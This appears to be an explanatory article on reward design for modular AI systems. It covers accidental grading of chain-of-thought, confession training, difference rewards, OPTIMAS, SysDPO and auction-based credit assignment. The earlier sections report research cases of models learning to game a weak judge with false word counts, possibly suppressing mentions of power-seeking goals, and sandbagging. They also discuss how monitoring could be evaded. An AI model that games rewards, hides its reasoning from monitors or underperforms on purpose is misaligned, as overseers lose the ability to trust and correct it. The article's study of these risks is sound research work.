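Redwood suggests that inspecting the reward's inputs in 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that none of the 100 is faulty is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But the same inspection would have only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of samples. An automatic test could cover many more samples by changing only the reasoning in a finished attempt, rerunning the reward code, and checking whether the reward changed. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

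The same article praised OpenAI for seemingly not basing rewards on its models' reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it discovered using a new automated system. OpenAI found no clear evidence that the grading made the reasoning less informative, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

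In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agrees, and judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise cause. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. In Redwood's hypothetical example, 0.1% of those attempts mention a dangerous goal and lose reward for it. That would be 15 in every million of all attempts, too few to change OpenAI's overall measurements noticeably, but training on a very large number of attempts might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood gives about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking goals or something similarly worrying.

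Redwood suspects that spillover may matter more than these accidents. It guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output and sometimes reason in the output itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally does this, and that rewards for text shown to users could therefore also change the private reasoning. Neither company has published a measurement that separates the effect of spillover from that of the accidents.

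The effects can also pass from one model to the next. Anthropic starts training new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, and some early models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A developer could therefore fix the reward code and still train a model that learned this habit from an earlier model's transcripts.

### Rewarding a confession for honesty alone

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another way the company has used separate rewards. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a report, called a confession, whose only purpose is honesty. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession on completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the answer's reward, so a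 model that cheats and admits it can earn both rewards.

This is reward targeting in the other direction, since the confession's reward applies only to the confession. However, OpenAI uses the same weights for the answer and the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that sharing weights may even help, because the model can draw on its own internal activity from when it wrote the answer. They have not yet tested whether this makes its confessions more accurate. With shared weights, training the answer to look good could also make the confession less candid.

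OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of all cases, including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have confessed to about 91% of its misbehaviour; if it misbehaved in a fifth, about 78%. Most of the missed cases involved genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed.

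The most informative experiment used a judge that was easy to fool. One task asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to label its sentences with the required word counts even when they were wrong. As training went on, the judge got worse at noticing when answers broke the instructions. The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet they became more honest, until the model admitted nearly every failure. In this experiment, at least, learning to game the reward for answers did not lead the model to game the reward for confessions.

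Barak and colleagues argue that this happens because telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession's reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward. A false confession might also fool the judge half the time, but a model that has cheated can point to what it did, which is easy to check. Honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts the true account more than half the time.

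The argument is weaker when the misbehaviour is hard to explain. Suppose the judge would notice an omission only 0.1% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation 5% of the time, and would penalise both equally. The model would then earn more reward on average by leaving the problem out. To reverse this, developers would have to penalise a detected omission more than 50 times as heavily as a misunderstood explanation, or improve the judge, perhaps by giving it more computing time than the model has. OpenAI's word-count experiment does not test this case, because a wrong count is easy to verify once pointed out.

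Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training, using a somewhat improved version of the method. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that the misbehavior had caused it to fail an objective. The exception was a test of deliberate underperformance, where confessions seemed to get worse. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to keep its score down.

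The amount of extra computation depends on how often developers ask for confessions. Because the judge does not need to know the correct answer to each task, developers can train confessions alongside ordinary tasks instead of only on special safety tests. OpenAI's experiments used relatively little computation and data, so they don't show whether the honesty would last through a full-scale training run. Confessions also report misbehaviour without preventing it. A developer who used them to decide which answers to penalise would link the two rewards again and give the model a reason to stop confessing.

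Confessions don't replace the chain of thought either. In preliminary tests, many of them about whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitor often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes helped. Because a confession follows a fixed format, it may leave out problems nobody thought to ask about, which free-form reasoning could reveal.

But the reasoning is useful only if models keep writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique that lets it work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Mind & Face and reward targeting can't protect reasoning that never becomes text. Confessions may be less vulnerable, since they still worked in OpenAI's tests when the model had written no chain of thought.

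## How can each module's reward be made to serve the whole?

Mind & Face and confessions give two parts of a model different incentives on purpose. More often, developers want every module to work towards the same result. They can give every module the global reward, but that reveals little about what each one contributed. Alternatively, they can give each module its own reward, designed so that the module can increase it only in ways that help the system.

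### When a local reward is aligned

Wu and colleagues, the developers of OPTIMAS, give a formal condition for this. Take one module, one input, and two outputs it might produce, y and y′. The module's local reward r is aligned with the global reward R if, for every input and every such pair,

r(y) ≥ r(y′) implies that the expected R after y ≥ the expected R after y′

The expectation averages over what the later modules might do with the output. The delivery robot's planner fails this test because its reward is higher for the tight route, even though the roomy route leads to more deliveries at either speed.

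The "or equal" rules out rewards that ignore the output. If a module earns 3 points whatever it does, r(y) ≥ r(y′) holds in both directions, so the condition is met only if all its outputs are equally good for the system. The condition also depends on the current behavior of the later modules, so an aligned reward may stop being aligned if one of them changes.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied a very similar property in the 1990s. They call a system "factored" if each agent's private reward ranks its possible actions in the same order as the global reward does, while the other agents' actions stay fixed. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* explains that in a factored system, agents that are good enough at raising their private rewards end up near a point where no agent can raise the global reward by itself.

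Game theorists have a related idea, the potential game. A game has a potential Φ if, whenever one player changes its action and the others don't,

change in that player's reward = change in Φ

Each improvement by any player then raises Φ, so the players can never return to an earlier combination of actions. With finitely many actions, they must eventually stop changing them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calls this its strongest convergence guarantee for learners that do not coordinate.

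But the delivery robot is also a potential game. Each module's reward depends only on its own choice, so the sum of the two rewards works as Φ. That sum is highest when the robot drives the tight route slowly, so the modules reliably end up with the worst result. A potential guarantees that the modules will settle on some combination of choices. For that combination to be good, Φ must also rise and fall with the global reward, as it does in a factored system.

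### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a system loses when each participant pursues its own reward. When the system's performance is measured as a cost, the price of anarchy is the cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. At an equilibrium, no participant can do better by changing only its own choice.

Garrido-Merchán illustrates the price of anarchy with Pigou's network, in which many drivers choose between two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The second road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers used each road, half would spend an hour and half would spend 30 minutes, an average of 0.75 hours. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the two averages, 1/0.75 = 4/3.

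A toll would close this gap, but better learning would not, because every driver is already making the best choice for itself. If drivers on the second road pay a toll worth x hours, their travel time and toll add up to 2x hours, so they use that road only until 2x = 1. Half of them then take each road, and the average journey falls to 0.75 hours. The toll works because it equals the delay that one more driver causes for everyone else.

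In any road network where delays increase linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. The same limit applies to the average result when drivers learn by trial and error, as long as each driver does at least as well in the long run as it would have by always taking its best single route. An engineer who can prove such a limit knows before training anything how far selfish learning could fall short of the best possible result.

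Giving selfish learners more options can also make them worse off. In another standard example, Braess's paradox, traffic splits evenly between two routes and each journey takes 1.5 units of time. Adding an instant link between the routes tempts every driver to use it, and each journey then takes 2 units. A system may therefore get worse when its modules gain new actions, even if the training is working properly.

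In Pigou's network, the global cost is the sum of the drivers' own costs. The delivery robot, however, loses a factor of 10/4 = 2.5 in deliveries even though it loses nothing in the sum of its local rewards. The price of anarchy is therefore informative only if engineers calculate it with the global reward.

### Difference rewards

Like the toll, a difference reward charges or pays a module for its effect on everything else:

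difference reward = global reward − global reward if the module had taken a default action

Suppose the robot's defaults are the tight route and slow driving. A module that keeps its default earns 0. The table shows what each module earns by switching.

| Switch | Other module's choice | Deliveries with the default | Deliveries after the switch | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner takes the roomy route | Slow | 4 | 5 | 1 |
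| Planner takes the roomy route | Fast | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Controller drives fast | Tight | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Controller drives fast | Roomy | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Both modules gain by switching whatever the other does, so deliveries rise from 4 to 10.

This works for any global reward and any fixed default, because the subtracted term does not depend on the module's action. Subtracting it leaves the reward differences between the module's possible actions unchanged. If the default were the roomy route, the planner would earn 0 for taking it and −1 or −4 for taking the tight one, and would still make the same choice. Difference rewards create what game theorists call a potential game, with the global reward as the potential.

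Giving every module the global reward would also produce a factored system, but subtracting removes noise. Suppose the global reward is the sum of 100 modules' contributions, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1. For any one module, the other 99 add noise with a standard deviation of about 10, which would hide a 1-point improvement in its own work for hundreds of trials. Subtracting cancels that noise completely. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* recommends such rewards over shared ones for this reason, and calls one version the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

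Some of the noise remains when modules interact. The planner's reward for the roomy route is still 1 or 4, depending on the controller. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that, in general, a system cannot both be factored and keep every agent's reward unaffected by the other agents.

Difference rewards give modules good incentives, but they can add up to more than the modules gained together. At 10 deliveries, the planner gets 4 and the controller gets 5, for a total of 9, although switching to the best row added only 6 deliveries. The total is too high because both modules get credit for the deliveries that required both changes. The table of deliveries doesn't determine how to divide the credit, but the Shapley value is one principled way to do it. It avoids the double counting by averaging each module's contribution over every order in which the modules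 could switch. The planner adds 1 delivery if it switches first and 4 if it switches second, so it gets 2.5. The controller adds 2 if it switches first and 5 if it switches second, so it gets 3.5, and the two shares sum to 6.

Difference rewards can mislead developers who use them to decide which modules to keep. If two subagents can each solve a problem alone, removing just one doesn't change the result, so both have a difference reward of 0. A developer who removed every module whose difference reward is 0 would remove both and lose the solution.

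### The price of the counterfactual

The subtracted term describes something that did not happen, so developers have to estimate it. The direct way is to run the system again with the module's action replaced by its default. If a system has five modules and its results vary enough that a reliable average needs 10 runs, developers need 10 runs to measure the global reward and another 50 to measure the five counterfactuals. In a pipeline, each extra run can start at the module whose action was replaced, which saves some computation.

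It is easy to rerun a maths problem but impossible to rerun a robot's afternoon of work in a real building. For the robot, the owner would need a simulator or a learned model, and the modules could then learn to exploit its errors.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to language models that work together. Each agent's reward is the team's result minus the result without that agent. An agent gets nothing if its partner would have answered correctly alone, so an agent that contributes little isn't rewarded for its partner's success.

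### How OPTIMAS learns its rewards

OPTIMAS tries to avoid most of these reruns by training a model to predict how each output will affect the final result. It builds the local reward for a module in four steps:

1. Run the system as far as the module, and have the module produce two different outputs from the same input.
2. Finish the run several times from each output, and average the global reward.
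3. Label the output with the higher average as the better one.
4. Train a scoring model to give the better output a higher score.

The training loss for each pair is −log σ(score of better output − score of worse output), where σ converts any number into a probability. The loss is 0.13 if the better output scores 2 points higher and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Wu and colleagues proved that, with ideal data, the scores that minimise this loss satisfy the alignment condition.

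OPTIMAS can then optimize each module against its own score, using whatever method suits that module. It trains the weights of some models with reinforcement learning, rewrites the prompts of others, and searches over settings such as how many documents to retrieve. Because the score comes from a model, OPTIMAS can test a new prompt for one module without running the others.

The scores become outdated as soon as a module changes. Suppose a module that extracts facts has learned to write long summaries because the answering module worked well with them. If a new prompt makes the answering module work better with short summaries, the extractor's reward now favours the wrong length. Modules further down the pipeline also start to receive unfamiliar inputs, and their scoring models may score the resulting outputs inaccurately. After each accepted change, OPTIMAS therefore collects a few new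 pairs and updates the scores, mixing in older pairs for stability.

As a last safeguard, OPTIMAS keeps a change only if the whole system earns a higher global reward on a small validation set. This check does not rely on the scores. In the experiments the set had 20 examples, so a useless change could sometimes pass by luck.

### What OPTIMAS achieved

Wu and colleagues compared OPTIMAS with several other tuning methods on five systems. Higher scores are better in every row.

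| System | Untuned | Best other method | OPTIMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 |
| Medical questions | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 |
| Biomedical search | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 |
| Questions that need several documents | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 |
| Writing code | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 |

The OPTIMAS paper reports an average gain of 11.92% over the best alternative, which slightly overstates the advantage. For recommendations, the paper compares OPTIMAS with the untuned system, although another method did better than that system. For code, it leaves out the untuned system, which was the best alternative. Measured against the strongest competitor on every task, the average gain is about 10.6%. Some test sets were also small. On product recommendation, the gain over the untuned system was about three more correct answers out of 99.

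OPTIMAS was nevertheless the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy, a popular tool for tuning prompts, raised the score by 11 points on questions that need several documents but lowered the recommendation score by 3.

The learned rewards are only roughly aligned. On new pairs of outputs, they scored the better one higher 78% of the time on average, and only 65% of the time for the medical system. But a language model given 20 examples and asked to judge the same outputs was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers deliberately tuned a module with worse-aligned rewards, the system usually improved less.

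Aligning local rewards with the global reward also passes any flaw in it on to the modules. On questions that need several documents, the global reward measured the overlap between the system's words and a reference answer, so extra words lowered it. One module's local reward came to score short outputs higher, and OPTIMAS rewrote that module's prompt to limit output length. This is an improvement if users want short answers, but if they wanted explanations, every module would be helping to raise the global reward while making the answers less useful.

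### Stuck where no single module can improve

Even perfectly aligned rewards do not guarantee the best system. The convergence theorem for OPTIMAS, which assumes that each module always has a single best setting, establishes only that the system converges to a point where changing any one module alone would not improve it.

The delivery robot has no such trap, because each switch helps by itself. Suppose instead that the roomy route is useless at low speed and the tight route is dangerous at high speed:

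| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 4 | 3 |
| Roomy | 3 | 10 |

A robot that starts with the tight route and slow driving stays with them. Changing only the route or only the speed lowers deliveries from 4 to 3, so an aligned reward discourages either change, and OPTIMAS's final check would reject it anyway. Difference rewards have the same weakness. Only a method that tries both changes together can find the combination that gives 10 deliveries. Wu and colleagues point out that this limit applies to any method that improves one part at a time.

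### Training on preferences about the whole system

Another approach drops local rewards and trains all the modules on judgements of the final output. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training language models. Given two answers to the same question, DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

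Their version, SysDPO, treats a whole run of the system as one answer. If one model writes a draft and a second turns it into the final answer, then

log-probability of the run = log-probability of the draft + log-probability of the answer given the draft

Each model appears in only one term, so it can learn from that term alone. This avoids the need to pass gradients through the text between the models, the usual obstacle to training such systems end to end.

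In one experiment, a language model wrote three captions and an image generator drew an image for each. The images had to show a steady increase in some quality, such as coldness. The table shows how often the three images came out in the right order. Random ordering would succeed about 17% of the time.

| System | Correct order (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32 |
| Only the image generator trained | 38 |
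| Only the language model trained | 65 |
| Both trained | 73 |
| Untrained, best of four attempts | 67 |

Most of the gain came from the language model, because the image generator can't correct captions that are in the wrong order. The same program scored the images in both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned to produce what that program scores highly.

In a second experiment, two small language models drafted and refined answers. A GPT-4 judge preferred the pair's answers to the reference answers 12.8% of the time before training, 16.6% after separate DPO training of each model, and 19.8% after SysDPO. SysDPO's advantage over separate training amounts to about six of the 193 test questions. The advantage was clearer in direct comparisons with the untrained pair, where the win rate was 66.4% after SysDPO and 57.3% after separate training.

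Wang and colleagues also proved that SysDPO can match people's preferences perfectly, given unlimited data in which every possible run has some chance of appearing. This condition would free the robot from its trap, because if the data include a run with the roomy route and fast driving, people's preference for it makes both choices more likely at once. But a system that never produces such a run will not learn from it, and the number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of modules.

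SysDPO works only with modules whose weights developers can train, while OPTIMAS can also tune the prompts of a model that another company runs. SysDPO also credits every part of a preferred run, including a poor draft that the second model fixed.

### Assigning credit in 2026

Several methods from 2026 address the problem of assigning credit to the right module. *TextResNet* (2026) describes how written feedback can reach the wrong one. If a search module fetches the wrong document and the answering module summarises it faithfully, feedback about the wrong answer may teach the answering module to make things up. *TextResNet* separates the errors a module made from those it received, and focuses tuning on modules that make many errors themselves.

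*CANTANTE* (2026) has a language model compare several runs and give each agent a credit between −1 and 1. Each agent tries several new prompts, which the method tests in sets containing one prompt from each agent. With four agents and five prompts each, it runs five combinations per question instead of all 625. Because the language model reads the full record of each run, it can assign credit even when every run gets the same final score. The method's weak point is its reliance on that model's judgement. The judge in the OPTIMAS experiments did no better than chance, although it saw only single outputs, not whole runs with their scores.

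Mixing local and global rewards may work better than using either alone. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) found this when training agents that build and search a shared memory. Weighting the global reward by each agent's estimated contribution gave better results than giving every agent the same share, and also improved the agents' scores on their own tasks.

### Auctions between modules

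In all these methods, a central program works out each module's reward. A market can instead set rewards through prices. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposed the Hayek Machine, in which modules bid for the right to act. In a later version, described in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, the highest bidder "owns" the world, pays its bid to the previous owner, and performs its action. It then keeps any reward and sells the world to the next bidder.

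Suppose three modules act in turn and the last one earns a reward of 10:

| Module | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 from B | 2 |
| B | 8 to A | 9 from C | 1 |
| C | 9 to B | 10 as reward | 1 |

A receives no reward directly, but it profits because it leaves the world in a state that B will pay for. A module that leaves the world in a worse state loses money and eventually goes bankrupt. Baum had argued in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that prices in such a market come to estimate future reward. The Hayek Machine solved harder block-stacking puzzles than any earlier learning program, but Baum had no proof that selfish bidding leads to the best policy.

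*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) studies a modified auction in which modules bid to act. If every module bids the true Q-value of its action, the highest bidder is always the module with the best action. But when the winner pays its own bid, a module makes no profit by bidding what its action is worth, so it bids less. The module before it, which receives that payment, then gets too little, and the credit shrinks at every step back.

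A Vickrey auction removes the incentive to misstate a bid by charging the winner the second-highest bid. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a module and the best rival bid is 7. The module wins, pays 7 and gains 3 if it bids an honest 10 or an inflated 12. If it bids 5, it loses the auction and gains nothing. If winning is worth only 5, an honest bid loses the auction and gains nothing, while a bid of 8 wins but leaves the module 2 worse off. Honesty is the best choice whatever the rivals do, because a module's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

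Linking many such auctions in a row creates a new problem, because the previous owner receives the highest bid but the winner pays only the second-highest. A module could bid 100, pay 5, and make the previous module's action look far more valuable than it is. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. They address it by giving every module a clone with the same action. The clone values the action equally, so if both bid honestly, the two highest bids are the same and the winner pays what the previous owner receives.

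In this market, a module's profit from acting is

profit = reward + γ × next winning bid − price paid

If all modules bid their true Q-values, no module can gain by changing its bid, and the system follows the best policy. All the modules' values are also based on the same future, unlike those of the Q-learning modules that waited forever between two prizes.

The theorem does not guarantee that the modules will learn to bid this way, because the market can also have bad equilibria. Suppose two modules without clones would create values of 1 and 2 but bid 100 and 0. The worse module wins, pays the other's bid of 0, and profits by 1. The better one would have to pay 100 to win, so neither has a reason to change its bid. A clone that shares the first module's weights would also bid about 100, so the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1 and learn to bid less.

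In a simple chain of six states with a reward at the end, the modules found the best policy only when they had clones. In another test, the modules were ready-made skills for opening a door and reaching one of two goals. When the researchers moved the reward from one goal to the other, the market adapted faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. Both tests used toy tasks, and cloning every module adds bidders that contribute no new actions.

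### Markets of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Qu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the Hayek Machine with language-model agents. The agents share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts, including one that determines when they may bid. Each agent pays rent between tasks. The system copies the richest agents with slight changes and removes bankrupt ones.

On a set of maths problems, agents limited to about 128 tokens of output each raised their joint accuracy from 15.9% to a best result of 57.0%, with a mean of 43.9% for the same setting. The same model working alone without the limit scored 51.9%. On financial research tasks, where each agent could use only one of four tools, accuracy rose from 45% to 60%, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%.

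This market doesn't guarantee honest bidding. Each winner pays its own bid, which is set just above the competing bids when the agent enters the market and never changes afterward. An agent that bids more than its work is worth goes bankrupt, so the market relies on selection instead of an incentive to bid truthfully. Qi and colleagues found that removing the auctions, the copying of rich agents, or the replacement of poor ones made the results worse.

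### Changing one module without disturbing the rest

Another advantage of auctions, illustrated by the burrito kitchen in the first section, is that when only one module needs to change, its correction should leave the others alone. In 2021, Chang and colleagues gave a criterion for this independence that engineers can check without training anything. Engineers draw a diagram of every calculation in the learning rule. The modules' corrections are independent if, given the record of the run and the current modules, no hidden quantity in the diagram feeds into more than one correction.

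Suppose three modules act in sequence and have each learned to expect a final reward of 0.8, with γ = 1. The task then changes so that the last action earns nothing. One learning rule compares each module's value with the final result, while the other, like an auction, compares it with the next module's bid.

| Module | Correction from the final result | Correction from the next bid |
|---|---|---|
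| First | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Second | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Third | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |

The first rule fails the criterion because it uses the same final result in all three corrections, and it penalises two modules that did nothing wrong. The second rule changes only the third module. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, always fail because the probabilities must sum to 1, so making one action less likely makes others more likely.

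Q-learning and Sarsa keep the modules' updates independent if the modules share no weights and the run never reaches the same state by two different routes, but this independence lasts for only one update. If the third module's bid stays low, the second module's next correction will be negative, and later updates will carry the loss back to earlier modules.

To distinguish the effect of independent corrections from that of separate weights, Chang and colleagues also tested a version of PPO with a separate network for each action. It adapted to a changed task faster than ordinary PPO but more slowly than the auction, so separate weights explained only part of the advantage. In another test, the programs learned one task, then a second, then returned to the first. The auction relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as ordinary PPO, but PPO with separate networks did equally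 well, so separate weights were apparently enough to prevent forgetting in this test.
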